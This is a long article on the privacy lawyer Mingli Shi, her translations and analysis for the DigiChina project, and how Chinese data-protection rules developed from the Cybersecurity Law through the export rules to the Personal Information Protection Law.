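# Mingli Shi: career and work on Chinese data regulation

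## Education, posts and the DigiChina project

Mingli Shi is a privacy lawyer with law degrees from China and the United States. She has translated and analysed Chinese data-protection rules with DigiChina, a collaborative project that translates and explains Chinese digital-policy documents for readers of English. DigiChina started at New America, a think tank in Washington, and now operates from Stanford University.

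People who read Chinese data law in English are most likely to come across Shi as a credited translator. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general privacy law, took effect on 1 November 2021. Rogier Creemers and Graham Webster based DigiChina's English version, *Translation* (2021), on the project's text of the second draft. Creemers, Shi, Lauren Dudley and Webster had translated the first draft, and the second-draft text built on their translation. The page *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* on NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, links to both the DigiChina version and the legislature's own English text.

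Shi has also written analysis. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base Personal Information Protection Law* (2021) lists a February 2019 timeline of Chinese data governance that she wrote with Samm Sacks and Webster, a December 2020 article she wrote alone, and a June 2021 interview with the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua that she published with Yehan Huang.

### Education and career

Almost everything on public record about Shi's career comes from two short, undated biographies. The fuller one, *Mingli Shi*, is on the website of The Sedona Conference, an American non-profit institute for research on law and policy. Shi earned a bachelor's degree in law (LL.B.) from the law school of Shanghai International Studies University, where she majored in international commercial law. She earned a J.D. from the George Washington University Law School, where she focused on technology law and constitutional law. She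 also practised at a law firm in China, presumably between the two degrees, but the Sedona biography doesn't name the firm or give the years.

The same biography mentions legal and policy research at "several tech law and policy institutions", which are also unnamed. It next lists a post as privacy attorney at the American chip company Qualcomm, where Shi worked mainly on privacy matters in the United States, the European Union and Asia. She holds three certifications from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), none of which tests Chinese law: CIPP/US for American privacy law, CIPP/E for European privacy law and CIPM for managing a privacy programme.

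A shorter biography on DigiChina's site describes Shi as a Tech Exchange Fellow, in a program funded jointly by the Media Democracy Fund and the Ford Foundation. It lists her interests at George Washington as information privacy, internet openness and telecommunications policy, which roughly matches Sedona's broader "tech law". It doesn't mention the Shanghai degree, the Chinese law firm or Qualcomm.

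During the fellowship, Shi was probably employed by a civil-society organisation, not by a foundation as the fellowship's name suggests. According to Media Democracy Fund's *Public Interest Technology Fellowships*, the programme began in 2015 and places people in such organisations to work on technology issues. Each host organisation creates a full-time staff position of at least twelve months, with salary and benefits, and the two funders add a matching grant. Shi's host and fellowship year are unknown because the fund's yearly lists of hosts don't name the fellows. Some of the hosts' work, such as advocacy on broadband privacy in Washington, would have suited her, and one 2016–17 host, the Open Technology Institute, is part of New America, but neither fact establishes that she worked at New America or any other particular organisation.

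The two biographies almost certainly describe different stages of her career, because the fellowship was full-time. DigiChina's seems to be the earlier one, since it describes the fellowship in the present tense, while Sedona's places her policy research in the past. DigiChina's biography still used the present tense in August 2026, when it was years out of date. The only firm date for any of her posts comes from *China Data Sovereignty*, a slide deck by McNicholas, Chen and Shi dated 1 October 2021. Its title page lists Shi as "Privacy Attorney, Qualcomm", alongside two lawyers from the firm Ropes & Gray.

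Sedona's biography of Shi very probably dates from after June 2019. It calls her a frequent contributor to the "Stanford-New America DigiChina Project", and Stanford and New America announced their partnership that month. Lawfare's *Graham Webster*, an old biography of DigiChina's editor, uses the same double name and describes the project as a joint effort of the two institutions. The latest possible date is harder to fix. New DigiChina work began to appear at Stanford alone in March 2021, but a contributor could easily have kept using the old name. Shi was at Qualcomm by October 2021, but it is uncertain when she started there and where she has worked since.

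Shi is best described as a contributor to DigiChina, since neither biography lists her on the staff of New America or Stanford, and the project relied heavily on people who had jobs elsewhere.

### DigiChina

In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster said the project began with several people at think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to explain Chinese laws and official language to readers without specialist knowledge or Chinese language skills. They worked informally at first and then approached New America, whose Cybersecurity Initiative became the project's home in 2017.

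The interview is undated, but Webster treats both a second Trump administration and a Biden administration as possible, which suggests it took place in 2020. By then DigiChina had published more than 80 translations and analyses from more than 40 contributors, including professors, students, people early in their careers and experienced analysts from government and industry. Webster argued that the work was needed because people in Washington often told him that China's technology policy was secret, although much of it was publicly available in Chinese. He also hoped the translations would get readers past labels such as "decoupling" and "cyber authoritarianism", which tend to lead people to conclusions before they have looked at the documents.

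On 6 June 2019, New America (2019) announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance. That programme opened the same day as part of the university's new Cyber Policy Center. Programme director Andrew Grotto and Webster introduced the partnership at the centre's launch (DigiChina, *Cyber Policy Center Launch*). Ian Wallace, who directed the Cybersecurity Initiative, said that DigiChina needed a university partner to achieve its potential.

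The project's early funding came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The Ford Foundation then gave a grant that Webster expected to "keep the lights on for two years", and later became the project's major funder. Ford supported both Shi's fellowship and the project she wrote for, though there is no sign that one led to the other.

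DigiChina moved to Stanford in two steps, which the project described in New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). From March 2021, all new work appeared at Stanford. In October 2021, DigiChina republished its older work there, going back to 2017, and said it would make any later corrections only in the Stanford copies. Those copies are therefore the ones to cite for Shi's pieces from 2018 to 2020, which date from the New America years, but their presence on a Stanford website is not evidence that she worked at Stanford. The Zhou Hanhua interview came out after March 2021, so it first appeared at Stanford.

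Accounts differ on which part of Stanford houses DigiChina. *DigiChina Portal der Stanford University zur Digitalisierung in China*, a page on the German information site Kooperation International, reproduces an earlier self-description that places the programme in the Cyber Policy Center and lists partnerships with the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands and "its former home at ...". In August 2026 DigiChina placed the programme directly in the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, the larger body to which the Cyber Policy Center belonged. The Tech Policy Press page *Graham Webster* places it in a different Stanford centre, the Center for International Security and Cooperation. Stanford may have moved the programme from one centre to another. DigiChina still described itself in 2026 as a working project, with Webster as its editor.

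### Shi's collaborators

Graham Webster edited most of what Shi published with DigiChina and co-wrote some of it. He came to the project from Yale Law School, where he was a senior fellow and lecturer from 2012 to 2017, responsible for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts and former officials. Before that he reported on technology from Beijing. DigiChina's *Graham Webster* and a biography updated in April 2025 by ChinaFile, an online magazine, list him as a research scholar and editor-in-chief at Stanford.

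Rogier Creemers co-founded DigiChina and, according to Webster, is a professor at the University of Leiden. Shi translated with him more than with any other colleague. Both are credited on the translations of the 2018 draft guidelines from China's police ministry and the first draft of the PIPL.

Samm Sacks wrote and translated with Shi in 2018 and 2019. An undated programme note on the podcast site Podbean lists Sacks as Cyber Policy Fellow at New America and senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, where Webster used to work. By then she had worked on Chinese technology policy for more than a decade, in the US government, in the private sector and at these two institutions.

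Sacks, Shi and Paul Triolo wrote the foreword to *Public Security Ministry Aligns With Chinese Data Protection Regime in Draft Rules* (2018), DigiChina's translation of the police ministry's draft. Triolo later worked with Creemers and Helen Toner on a DigiChina analysis of China's 2021 draft rules on recommendation algorithms.

### Chinese rules and regulators

The documents these people translated vary greatly in legal force. In their slides, McNicholas and colleagues place the constitution, the civil code and the criminal law at the top, followed by statutes on cybersecurity and data, regulations for particular sectors and places, implementing rules, and finally national standards and policy guidelines, which they call "soft" law. English titles don't reliably show which layer a document belongs to. "Measures" are usually binding, while a "specification" may be only a recommendation.

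| Kind of document | Who writes it | Binding? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (China's legislature) or its Standing Committee | Yes | The Cybersecurity Law |
| Regulation, in the broad sense | The State Council (China's cabinet), a ministry or regulator, or a local authority | Yes, within the limits of the laws above it | The Cybersecurity Review Measures, in force since June 2020 |
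| Recommended national standard | A technical committee | No, though regulators use it as a yardstick | The Personal Information Security Specification |
| Draft for comment | Whichever authority is preparing the rule | No | The first draft of the PIPL |

For most of the period in which Shi was writing, the central statute was the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 June 2017. Legal 500, a directory of law firms, calls it the cornerstone of China's legislation on cybersecurity and data privacy. China's existing provisions on personal information were spread across separate rules on telecommunications, consumer rights, credit reporting and other subjects. The new law applied generally to personal data that anyone collected over information networks, according to Freshfields' *Where are we now with data protection law in China* (2018).

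It also restricted exports of data. Under Article 37, operators of "critical information infrastructure" must store in China the personal information and "important data" that they gather there. If they need to send such data abroad for business reasons, they must first pass a security assessment. The difficulty was that the law left the key terms and the procedure to later rules. In September 2018 Freshfields expected the whole package of supporting measures to come into force from the beginning of 2019. That turned out to be optimistic. In late January 2019 DigiChina's *What China's 2018 Internet Governance Tells Us About What's Next* (2019) was still waiting for definitions of "important data" and of the operators in question. A new draft on transfers of personal information followed in June 2019, and yet another draft on outbound transfers in October 2021, more than four years after the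 law took effect. (China has since amended the law itself, as the law blog Inside Privacy has reported.)

A rule of any rank may be released as a draft for comment, and this stage can be short or very long. The PIPL went from its first public draft in October 2020 to adoption on 20 August 2021, with one more published draft in between. The transfer rules went out for comment several times. Companies had to plan around drafts that were not binding and might change, which is one reason prompt English translations of them were useful.

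Companies take standards seriously even though they are not legally binding. The main example is the Specification, in effect from May 2018. IAPP's *Old rules, new specification for data protection in mainland China* treats it as guidance and traces it to an earlier guidance document of 2012. Its force comes from the Cybersecurity Law. That law requires consent, for example, and the Specification describes in detail how a company can obtain valid consent, which gives officials a way to judge whether the company has met its legal duty. Sacks and colleagues noted in December 2018 that the government had already used the Specification as a reference in enforcement actions. DigiChina reported a month later that regulators did so frequently, and that they also consulted it when deciding which businesses should benefit from certain preferential policies.

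The National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260) produced the Specification. It is under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, but is much older than the CAC. Sacks and colleagues argue that TC260 draws some of its legitimacy from the CAC's role in coordinating the ministries. The CAC also has a large role in data exports, because the Cybersecurity Law makes it responsible for developing the security assessment with other government departments.

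Since 2007, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's police ministry, has run the Multi-Level Protection System, which sets security requirements for computer systems according to how sensitive they are. A draft regulation released in June 2018 would have updated and widened this system. The Cybersecurity Law also includes it, but only as one of six major regulatory systems, and Sacks and colleagues saw signs of tension between the ministry's long-standing scheme and the newer regime that overlapped with it. The MPS had been mostly absent from the regulation of personal information until 30 November 2018, when it released its own draft guidelines on the subject. DigiChina published an English translation three days later, with Shi among the translators.

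## Analysis of China's data rules, 2018 and 2019

Shi worked on the translation of the police ministry's draft Guidelines and on the foreword. DigiChina also credits Creemers, Sacks and a contributor identified only as Cindy L. for the translation. Eight weeks later, Shi published her own essay on China's internet rules. The foreword and the essay contain guesses about unfinished rules, and most of those guesses can now be checked against later events.

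### The police ministry's draft Guidelines

Sacks and colleagues thought the most important thing about the draft was that the ministry had issued it. This was the ministry's "first major foray" into protecting personal information, an area where Chinese agencies were already arguing over authority and jurisdiction, and over how to fit older systems into the new framework for data.

The ministry drew heavily on the Specification. The draft Guidelines cite it as an "indispensable" reference and take several definitions from it. But the Specification focuses more on individual rights, such as consent to collection, while the Guidelines mostly list technical and administrative steps for companies. Under the draft, companies should check the backgrounds of the staff they hire for data-security posts and have them sign secrecy agreements. Outside visitors should apply in writing and have an escort.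 Systems that hold personal data should use at least two methods to verify a user's identity, one of them cryptographic. As the foreword notes, however, the draft also gives people rights to see and correct their data.

The emphasis makes sense because, according to the draft's introduction, the police drew on their investigations of crimes involving personal data. They wrote the draft with experts from a Beijing business association, a Beijing university and the ministry's Third Research Institute.

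Sacks and colleagues expected the Guidelines, though non-binding, to have "considerable practical force", as the Specification already did. Laskai and Segal (2019), in *The Encryption Debate in China*, also reported that officials cited violations of the Specification during audits and investigations. The prediction was reasonable, since the draft is, by its own terms, a reference for departments that inspect companies.

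The foreword also discusses the ministry's older security-grading scheme and its overlap with the Cybersecurity Law. The scheme has five levels, which the translators explain in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's English translation of the current law. A successful attack on a level 1 system would harm individuals or organisations but not public order or national security, while one on a level 5 system would pose an exceptionally severe threat to national security. The draft Guidelines use level 3 as the basic technical requirement for protecting personal information, which extends the ministry's scheme into a field where the CAC and TC260 had been setting the rules.

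Part of the overlap comes from the Cybersecurity Law itself, which builds its extra protection for critical information infrastructure on top of the grading scheme. Sacks and colleagues suggested that the Guidelines might help the ministry keep its planned update of the scheme consistent with TC260's standards. Six months later, Laskai and Segal found that the CAC and the MPS still hadn't clarified how the grading scheme related to the infrastructure rules.

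The foreword mentions artificial intelligence in one clause, as an example of a technology whose development the new data rules could affect, but doesn't explain how.

They were less accurate about how close the draft was to completion. They wrote that "several obvious drafting errors" suggested it might be further from its final form than some other drafts. The translation marks repeated item letters and a reference to "the highest manager or the highest manager". But such errors are quick to fix and are weak evidence of whether officials agree on the substance, and the MPS released the final version on 19 April 2019, less than five months after the draft. In her January essay, Shi correctly expected the final text "in the coming months".

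The final Guidelines largely fit the foreword's description. The law firm Covington found them more prescriptive than the Specification about a company's organisation and technical security. It expected the ministry and local police to use them as a reference in inspections, although they still weren't binding. Unlike the Specification, they specifically tell companies to notify the police after a security incident. The notice must be "timely", but the Guidelines set no deadline.

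Another law firm, Reed Smith, reported that the rules also prohibit mass collection of data on Chinese citizens' ethnicity, political views and religious beliefs. Users can opt out of profiling for targeted advertising or personalised news, and companies need express consent if profiling could have legal consequences, as in credit services. One clause requires companies to store in China the personal information they collect there. The Cybersecurity Law imposes that duty only on operators of critical information infrastructure, and Covington was unsure whether the ministry meant to extend it to everyone else.

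### The January 2019 essay

DigiChina's current copy of "What China's 2018 Internet Governance Tells Us About What's Next" has no byline, but Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2019) name Shi as the writer in *DigiChina Digest*. The attribution is secure because their digest came out on New America's site on 22 February 2019, less than a month after the essay, and Webster had helped edit the essay.

Shi's main theme was a conflict between the Chinese government's desire for control and its desire for a booming digital economy, which helps to maintain support for its rule. The government promotes "cyber sovereignty", the idea that the internet is an extension of the physical world and that the state should regulate it just as intensively. But growth sometimes requires less control, because businesses benefit from easy flows of data and open competition. In the essay, which DigiChina published on 28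 January 2019, Shi argued that the balance between "the need to control and the need to develop" would do much to determine how China governed the internet.

Her clearest example of the conflict is blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records without a central authority. New rules required blockchain services to censor information, register users' real identities and give the government technical assistance. Shi thought these requirements contradicted blockchain's basic design and could hold back its development in China. The rules extended China's existing approach to online platforms, which are strictly liable for what users post. American law generally exempts platforms from that liability.

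Shi was more positive about the rules that protect people from companies. The E-Commerce Law, in force since 1 January 2019, requires businesses to help users see, correct and erase their data. A business that tailors search results to a customer's habits must also offer results that aren't personalised.

But she doubted that these protections would amount to an effective system, in large part because of the state. Businesses in China generally have to hand over information that the government requests, and the E-Commerce Law reinforced that duty. The government also planned to introduce its Social Credit System by 2020 but had said little publicly about how the system would collect and share personal data. Shi also pointed to "selective and arbitrary law enforcement" and the lack of an efficient way for people to enforce their rights, problems that better drafting alone would not solve.

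Later evidence mostly supports Shi on government access. Kokas, in *China's 2021 Data Security Law*, found that the 2020 revision of the Specification gave consumers more control over how companies use their data but didn't restrict government access. Shi's claim about selective enforcement is harder to test. Kokas describes "asymmetrical responses" to corporate violations, from higher taxes to bans on employees leaving the country, which fits Shi's concern but doesn't show how common the problem is.

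### Encryption

Shi was also worried about a 2017 draft encryption law. Covington's *China Releases Draft Encryption Law* (2017) explained that authorities could have required telecommunications companies and internet service providers to give "decryption technology support" for national security or criminal investigations. China's anti-terrorism law already contained a similar duty, but only for terrorism. The legal publisher Conventus Law (2017) warned that the draft would let the authorities cite economic, social or strategic reasons as well. Shi called the decryption duty worrying, though expected. She also saw potential for abuse in the regulator's proposed powers to inspect sites, copy materials and seal up equipment and premises.

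The new draft that China's legislature released on 5 July 2019 no longer included the decryption duty. Perkins Coie's *China’s New Draft Encryption Law* described this deletion as the most important change. The firm expected the law to take several more years, but the legislature adopted it on 26 October 2019, under the English name Cryptography Law, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. Shi had reported only that China planned to have the law by 2023.

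NPC Observer's *NPCSC Passes Cryptography Law, Grants State Supervision Commission Rulemaking Power* (2019) confirmed that the final text omitted the duty. The law also promises equal treatment for foreign and domestic commercial cryptography, and exempts mass-market products from import licences and export controls. The official English text in China Daily's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) is also milder on supervision. Article 31 provides for routine supervision and random inspections, but doesn't mention copying materials or sealing premises, and it forbids officials from demanding source code.

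Shi had described the 2017 draft accurately, but the law turned out better than she feared. Other laws still require companies to help the government access encrypted data. Laskai and Segal describe how the duty to provide technical and decryption assistance grew through the Counterterrorism Law of 2015 and the National Intelligence Law of 2017. The Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and national security agencies.

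Apple announced in January 2018 that it would move Chinese users' iCloud data to a Chinese provider, and later clarified that the encryption keys would go to China as well. Laskai and Segal think the duty to assist the authorities played a role, along with rules on joint ventures and local storage. They also observed in 2019 that no major Chinese app used end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the service provider from reading messages.

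The law firm Harris Sliwoski took a much more negative view of the new Cryptography Law than NPC Observer did. The firm said China's wider cybersecurity system was meant to make networks opaque to "bad actors" but transparent to the government and the Communist Party. Both assessments can be right, because the law loosened the rules for selling encryption products but didn't repeal the older duties to assist the state.

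### The Data Security Law

When Shi wrote her essay, the Data Security Law had no public draft and was only an entry in the legislature's plan for 2018 to 2023. She expected it to be closely tied to the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law, and to focus particularly on data from important sectors such as critical infrastructure.

That was a good forecast. The law took effect on 1 September 2021, within the planned period, and Kokas considers the explicit link between data security and national security one of its central features. It covers activities outside China that harm the country's national security or public interest, and it penalises companies that hand data to foreign authorities without approval. It doesn't define a national-security interest or describe the security review in detail. Kokas thinks the vagueness is deliberate because it extends the law's potential reach.

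The law also left room for the kind of rivalry that Sacks, Shi and Triolo had described in 2018. Regions and industries have to work out their own categories of sensitive data, and Kokas expected agencies to compete for control because data is valuable. Two researchers at the police ministry's Third Research Institute, which had helped draft the Guidelines, criticised the law's second draft as unclear about how agencies would handle data-security issues between them.

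### Data exports

Shi's weakest forecast was about the rules for sending data abroad. In January 2019, after several drafts in 2017 and little public progress in 2018, she expected final details on the security assessment "soon".

Instead, the CAC released another draft on 13 June 2019. It covered only personal information but would have applied to far more companies than the Cybersecurity Law's export rule. DigiChina's *Personal Information Outbound Transfer Security Assessment Measures (Draft for Comment)* (2019) shows that every network operator would have needed an assessment from its provincial regulator before exporting personal information. A company would have had to apply separately for each foreign recipient and repeat the assessment every two years. The draft did address another of Shi's concerns, redress, by requiring export contracts to let individuals claim damages from the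 Chinese company, the foreign recipient or both.

The CAC didn't publish final assessment measures until 7 July 2022, almost three and a half years after Shi's essay. Rules on standard contracts, which companies can use for some smaller transfers of personal information, followed on 22 February 2023.

Then the government loosened the system. New rules took effect on 22 March 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* includes a translation. They keep the security assessment for the largest and most sensitive transfers. For companies that don't operate critical information infrastructure, the basic thresholds are as follows, counting the people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year:

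| Data sent abroad | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | No assessment, standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive personal information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | A standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive personal information on 1 million people or more | A CAC security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | A standard contract or certification |
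| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | A CAC security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | A CAC security assessment |

Transfers necessary for ordinary dealings such as hotel bookings, cross-border payments and visa applications are exempt. An assessment now lasts three years instead of two, and companies can apply to extend it for another three. Free-trade zones can list the data that still needs one of these procedures, and companies in those zones can export everything else without them.

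The rules still don't define "important data", but a company needs to apply for an assessment on the ground that its data is important only if a government department or regional authority has told it so or said so publicly. Companies still have a general duty to identify and declare important data.

Geopolitechs links the relaxation to complaints from foreign and private Chinese companies and to China's difficult economic situation. It also describes it as a compromise between officials focused on security and those focused on development, which closely resembles the conflict Shi described in 2019. She correctly explained how the rules would develop but was years off on when they would arrive.

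### The amended Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 China amended the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since its adoption in 2016, with effect from 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) describes the changes as mainly about enforcement, with higher fines that bring the law closer to the Data Security Law and the PIPL. The largest fine for failing to meet the basic security duties is now 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), which applies when the consequences are exceptionally severe, for example when critical infrastructure loses its main functions.

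According to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, the amendments leave network operators' obligations unchanged but widen the government's power to act against activities abroad that endanger China's cybersecurity. CSET considers the new language on artificial intelligence the most notable change. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms and risk monitoring.

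The provisions closest to Shi's concerns remain in the law. Article 30 requires companies to assist police and national security agencies, and Article 39 governs how operators of critical infrastructure store and export data. Article 32 allows government departments to use information they obtain through cybersecurity protection work only for cybersecurity, but that restriction doesn't cover everything the police may obtain in a criminal investigation, where the Article 30 duty applies.

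## Translations of the privacy standard and the draft privacy law

Before China had a general privacy law, its most detailed rules on personal information were in the Specification. DigiChina published an English translation on 8 February 2019 without naming the translators, and Tai and colleagues didn't name them when announcing it. Two months earlier, the project had named everyone who worked on its translation of the police ministry's Guidelines, as the page by Sacks and colleagues shows. There is no evidence that Shi translated any of the Specification, but she may have helped, since her timeline of Chinese data governance, written with Sacks and Webster, came out the same day. She is explicitly credited for the translation of the first draft of the PIPL, in October 2020.

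### The Personal Information Security Specification

Under the 2018 standard, a company should tell people what it will collect for each product function and why, and get their consent first. For sensitive information, such as bank account numbers, health data and location data, it should get explicit consent, through either a written statement or a deliberate act such as ticking a box. If optional functions need sensitive information, users should be able to accept or reject them one by one, and the company shouldn't cut off or degrade the core service for those who refuse.

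The standard also lists eleven exceptions to consent. National Law Review, an American legal publication, compared them with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It found some of the Chinese exceptions broader, including those for fixing product faults and for news reporting.

Under the standard, companies should collect only the information a function can't work without, and no more often than the function requires. Navigation software that works offline and keeps location data on the user's phone doesn't "collect" that data, as the standard defines the term. The rules on profiling depend on where the data comes from. A direct profile uses a person's own information, while an indirect one uses other sources, such as data about a group the person belongs to. The standard accepts direct profiles for judging someone's credit but suggests indirect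 ones for advertising.

Under its rule on automated decisions, a company should offer a way to complain if a system makes a decision that significantly affects someone, such as setting the size of a loan or screening candidates for interviews. The company should normally answer within 30 days, with a reasonable explanation. The rule doesn't give people a right to refuse the automated decision.

The Chinese standard supplies the English terms "personal data subject", for the person the information is about, and "personal data controller", for whoever decides how to use it. The translators noted that they changed "data" to "information" in both, to follow the plain meaning of the Chinese. This was sensible, because Chinese law treats personal information and "important data" as different categories. DigiChina's *The Evolution of China's Data Governance Regime* (2019), the timeline Shi co-wrote,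 cites the standard's lead drafter, Hong Yanqing, as saying that personal information concerns people's control over their own data, while important data concerns national security and the economy.

They also left out the foreword and the appendices, even though Tai and colleagues advertised a "full translation". This omission mattered for companies trying to comply, because the appendices list types of personal and sensitive information, explain how to obtain explicit consent and cover the content of privacy policies. *Before and after China's new Data Laws* (2023), a study of privacy in apps, reports that the 2020 edition of the standard also includes mock-ups of consent requests.

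The translation was soon out of date. TC260 had released a draft revision of the standard nine days before DigiChina published the translation. The draft banned forcing users to accept bundled data collection and gave them a right to opt out of personalised news feeds and search results. The revised standard took effect on 1 October 2020, according to China Justice Observer's *Information Security Technology—Personal Information Security Specification*. The Chinese government has published its own English text of the revision, and DigiChina's page now links to it.

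### The first draft of the PIPL

Shi, Creemers and Lauren Dudley translated the 70-article draft PIPL, and Webster edited their work, though DigiChina's later pages list Webster as a fourth translator. The translation is dated 21 October 2020, the same day the draft was released according to Conventus Law (2021).

Two months later Shi discussed the draft in *China’s Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020). She thought the draft largely followed mainstream approaches to data protection around the world, with notice, consent, individual rights and a full set of duties for companies. She also noted that it briefly covered newer subjects such as algorithmic transparency and facial recognition.

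One of the draft's main changes was to make consent less central. Conventus Law explains that consent had long been the only legal basis for processing personal information in Chinese law. Article 13 of the draft added others, including the performance of a contract, legal duties and emergencies. The Specification, a non-binding standard, already had similar exceptions. The draft offset these additions by requiring a stricter form of consent for some of the riskier uses of data. DigiChina initially gave this form of consent a misleading English name.

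### "Separate consent" and "handlers"

The Chinese term 单独同意 appears in six articles of the draft privacy law. DigiChina first translated it as "specific consent", but changed this to "separate consent" throughout on 5 January 2021, after consultations it didn't describe.

The correction matters because "specific" already has a meaning under the GDPR, which requires every valid consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is "specific" when the person agrees to a particular purpose and not to the use of their data in general. A lawyer trained on the GDPR could have taken "specific consent" for ordinary consent and concluded that the Chinese draft required nothing extra. DigiChina had also used the word in the European sense in its translation of the Specification, where explicit consent has to be "freely given, specific, clear, and unequivocal".

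单独 means "alone", so "separate consent" suggests that a person must agree to one particular use by itself, and that accepting a general privacy policy isn't enough. By contrast, the "explicit consent" that the GDPR sometimes requires for sensitive data concerns how clearly the person expresses agreement. The two systems are more similar in practice than in wording, because the GDPR also discourages companies from bundling unrelated consents.

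The draft didn't define separate consent. Clifford Chance's *Update in the PRC Data Regulatory* (2021) noted that the draft now divided consent into "consent", "separate consent" and "written consent", and that companies would need more guidance on applying them. In *Personal Data, Global Effects*, an analysis for DigiChina, Lee (2021) warned that obtaining separate consent could be a major burden. Her article came out the day before the correction and already used the new term, with "specific consent" as an alternative. DigiChina hasn't said who chose the original wording or whether Shi took part in the consultations.

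Lee also explained the difficult choice to translate 处理者 as "handler". European law distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", which processes the data on the controller's behalf. Earlier Chinese rules called the controller 控制者 ("controller"), but the draft PIPL used 处理者, which elsewhere in Chinese had meant "processor" in the European sense. DigiChina chose "handler" to avoid the confusion. The draft calls the company that works on a handler's behalf an "entrusted party".

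Not everyone has followed DigiChina in using "handler". *Before and after China's new Data Laws* refers to the duties of "personal information processors", which is a natural translation of the Chinese. The law's main duties fall on the companies that make the decisions, but a European reader could easily conclude from "processors" that they fall on contractors. "Handler" is therefore the safer translation, although it is awkward in English.

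### An example: sending location histories abroad

Suppose a Chinese company runs a jogging app and wants to send its users' location histories to a firm in Singapore for that firm's own market research. Several articles of the October 2020 draft would apply.

Article 29 lists location tracking as sensitive personal information, so the company would need a specific purpose and sufficient necessity to handle it. Article 18 would require the company to tell users who it is, what information it collects, why and how, how long it keeps the information and how they can exercise their rights. Under Article 31, it would also have to explain why it needs this sensitive information and how its use affects them. If the company relies on consent, Article 30 requires separate consent.

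Article 24 applies to sharing the data. The company would have to tell users the Singapore firm's identity and contact details, what information the firm will receive, and how and why the firm will use it. The company would then need separate consent to the sharing. If the Singapore firm only analysed the data on the app company's instructions, it would instead be an entrusted party under Article 22, which requires an agreement and supervision, and Article 24 probably wouldn't apply.

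Because the data is leaving China, Article 39 requires a similar notice about the foreign recipient, together with an explanation of how users can exercise their rights against it. It also requires separate consent. On top of that, the company has to meet at least one of the conditions in Article 38:

- it passes a security assessment organised by the CAC;
- a specialised body certifies its protection of personal information;
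- it signs an agreement with the Singapore firm on both sides' rights and duties, and supervises how the firm handles the data;
- it meets another condition set by law or by the CAC.

A very large app might have to follow the Cybersecurity Law's rule on domestic storage and security assessments, which Article 40 extends to any handler with more personal information than a threshold set by the CAC. Article 54 requires companies of any size to assess the risks in advance and keep the report for at least three years.

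The company could therefore need three separate consents, for handling the location data, sharing it and exporting it. The draft left open whether one request could cover both the sharing and the export when the recipient was the same firm. Lee thought the draft also sent "mixed signals" on whether a contract under Article 38 was enough for an export, or whether the company also needed the notice and consent in Article 39. The stricter reading fits the text better, because Article 39 makes no exception for companies that have signed a contract.

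Users who refused could keep using the app. Article 17 forbids a company from denying service to users who refuse unless the information is necessary for the service, and recording a run does not require market research in Singapore. Serious violations could cost the company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue.

### Automated decisions

Article 25 is the part of the draft closest to AI regulation. It covers computer programs that use personal information to analyse, assess and decide on matters such as people's habits, interests, finances, health or credit. The definition includes both simple scoring software and more advanced systems.

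The article requires companies to make their automated decision-making transparent and its results fair and reasonable. People who believe that such a decision has a major influence on their rights and interests can demand an explanation and refuse to let the company decide by automated means alone. Companies that use automated systems for marketing or to push content to users must also offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics.

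The draft would help a bank customer whose loan application was rejected by a program a good deal. Under the Specification, the customer could complain and expect an answer. Under the draft, the customer could also reject a decision made only by the program. But the draft didn't specify how detailed the bank's explanation had to be, or what should happen after the customer rejected the decision, for example whether an employee had to review the application afresh or could simply approve the program's result.

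The second draft, of April 2021, changed when these rights apply. In DigiChina's translation, an automated decision must have a major influence on the person; previously, the person only had to believe that it did. This makes the rule more predictable for companies but harder for individuals to use, since a company can now dispute whether the influence was major. The draft also let marketers give customers a way to refuse instead of offering them an option without targeting.

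The final law added a rule on prices, which Tech Observer's *China plunges into digital regulatory regime* describes as a ban on using big data to discriminate against existing customers, for instance by charging them more than new customers for the same thing. The ban covers unreasonable differences in treatment, so ordinary discounts can remain legal. The final law also kept the duty to assess risks in advance, which Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* compares to the data protection impact assessment in the GDPR.

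### From the draft to the law

The law that China's legislature passed in August 2021 has 74 articles, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *China's Personal Information Protection Law Taking Effect Soon* (2021). Most of the rules in the jogging example are still in the law, though some have new article numbers.

| Subject | Draft of October 2020 | Law of August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bases for handling personal information | Consent and five others (Article 13) | Consent and six others (Article 13) |
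| Sharing with another company | Notice and separate consent (Article 24) | Notice and separate consent, if the recipient is itself a handler (Article 23) |
| Location tracking | Sensitive; any consent must be separate (Articles 29 and 30) | The same (Articles 28 and 29) |
| Export by contract | An agreement on both sides' rights and duties (Article 38) | A contract that follows the CAC's standard contract (Article 38) |
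| Notice and separate consent for exports | Required (Article 39) | Required (Article 39) |
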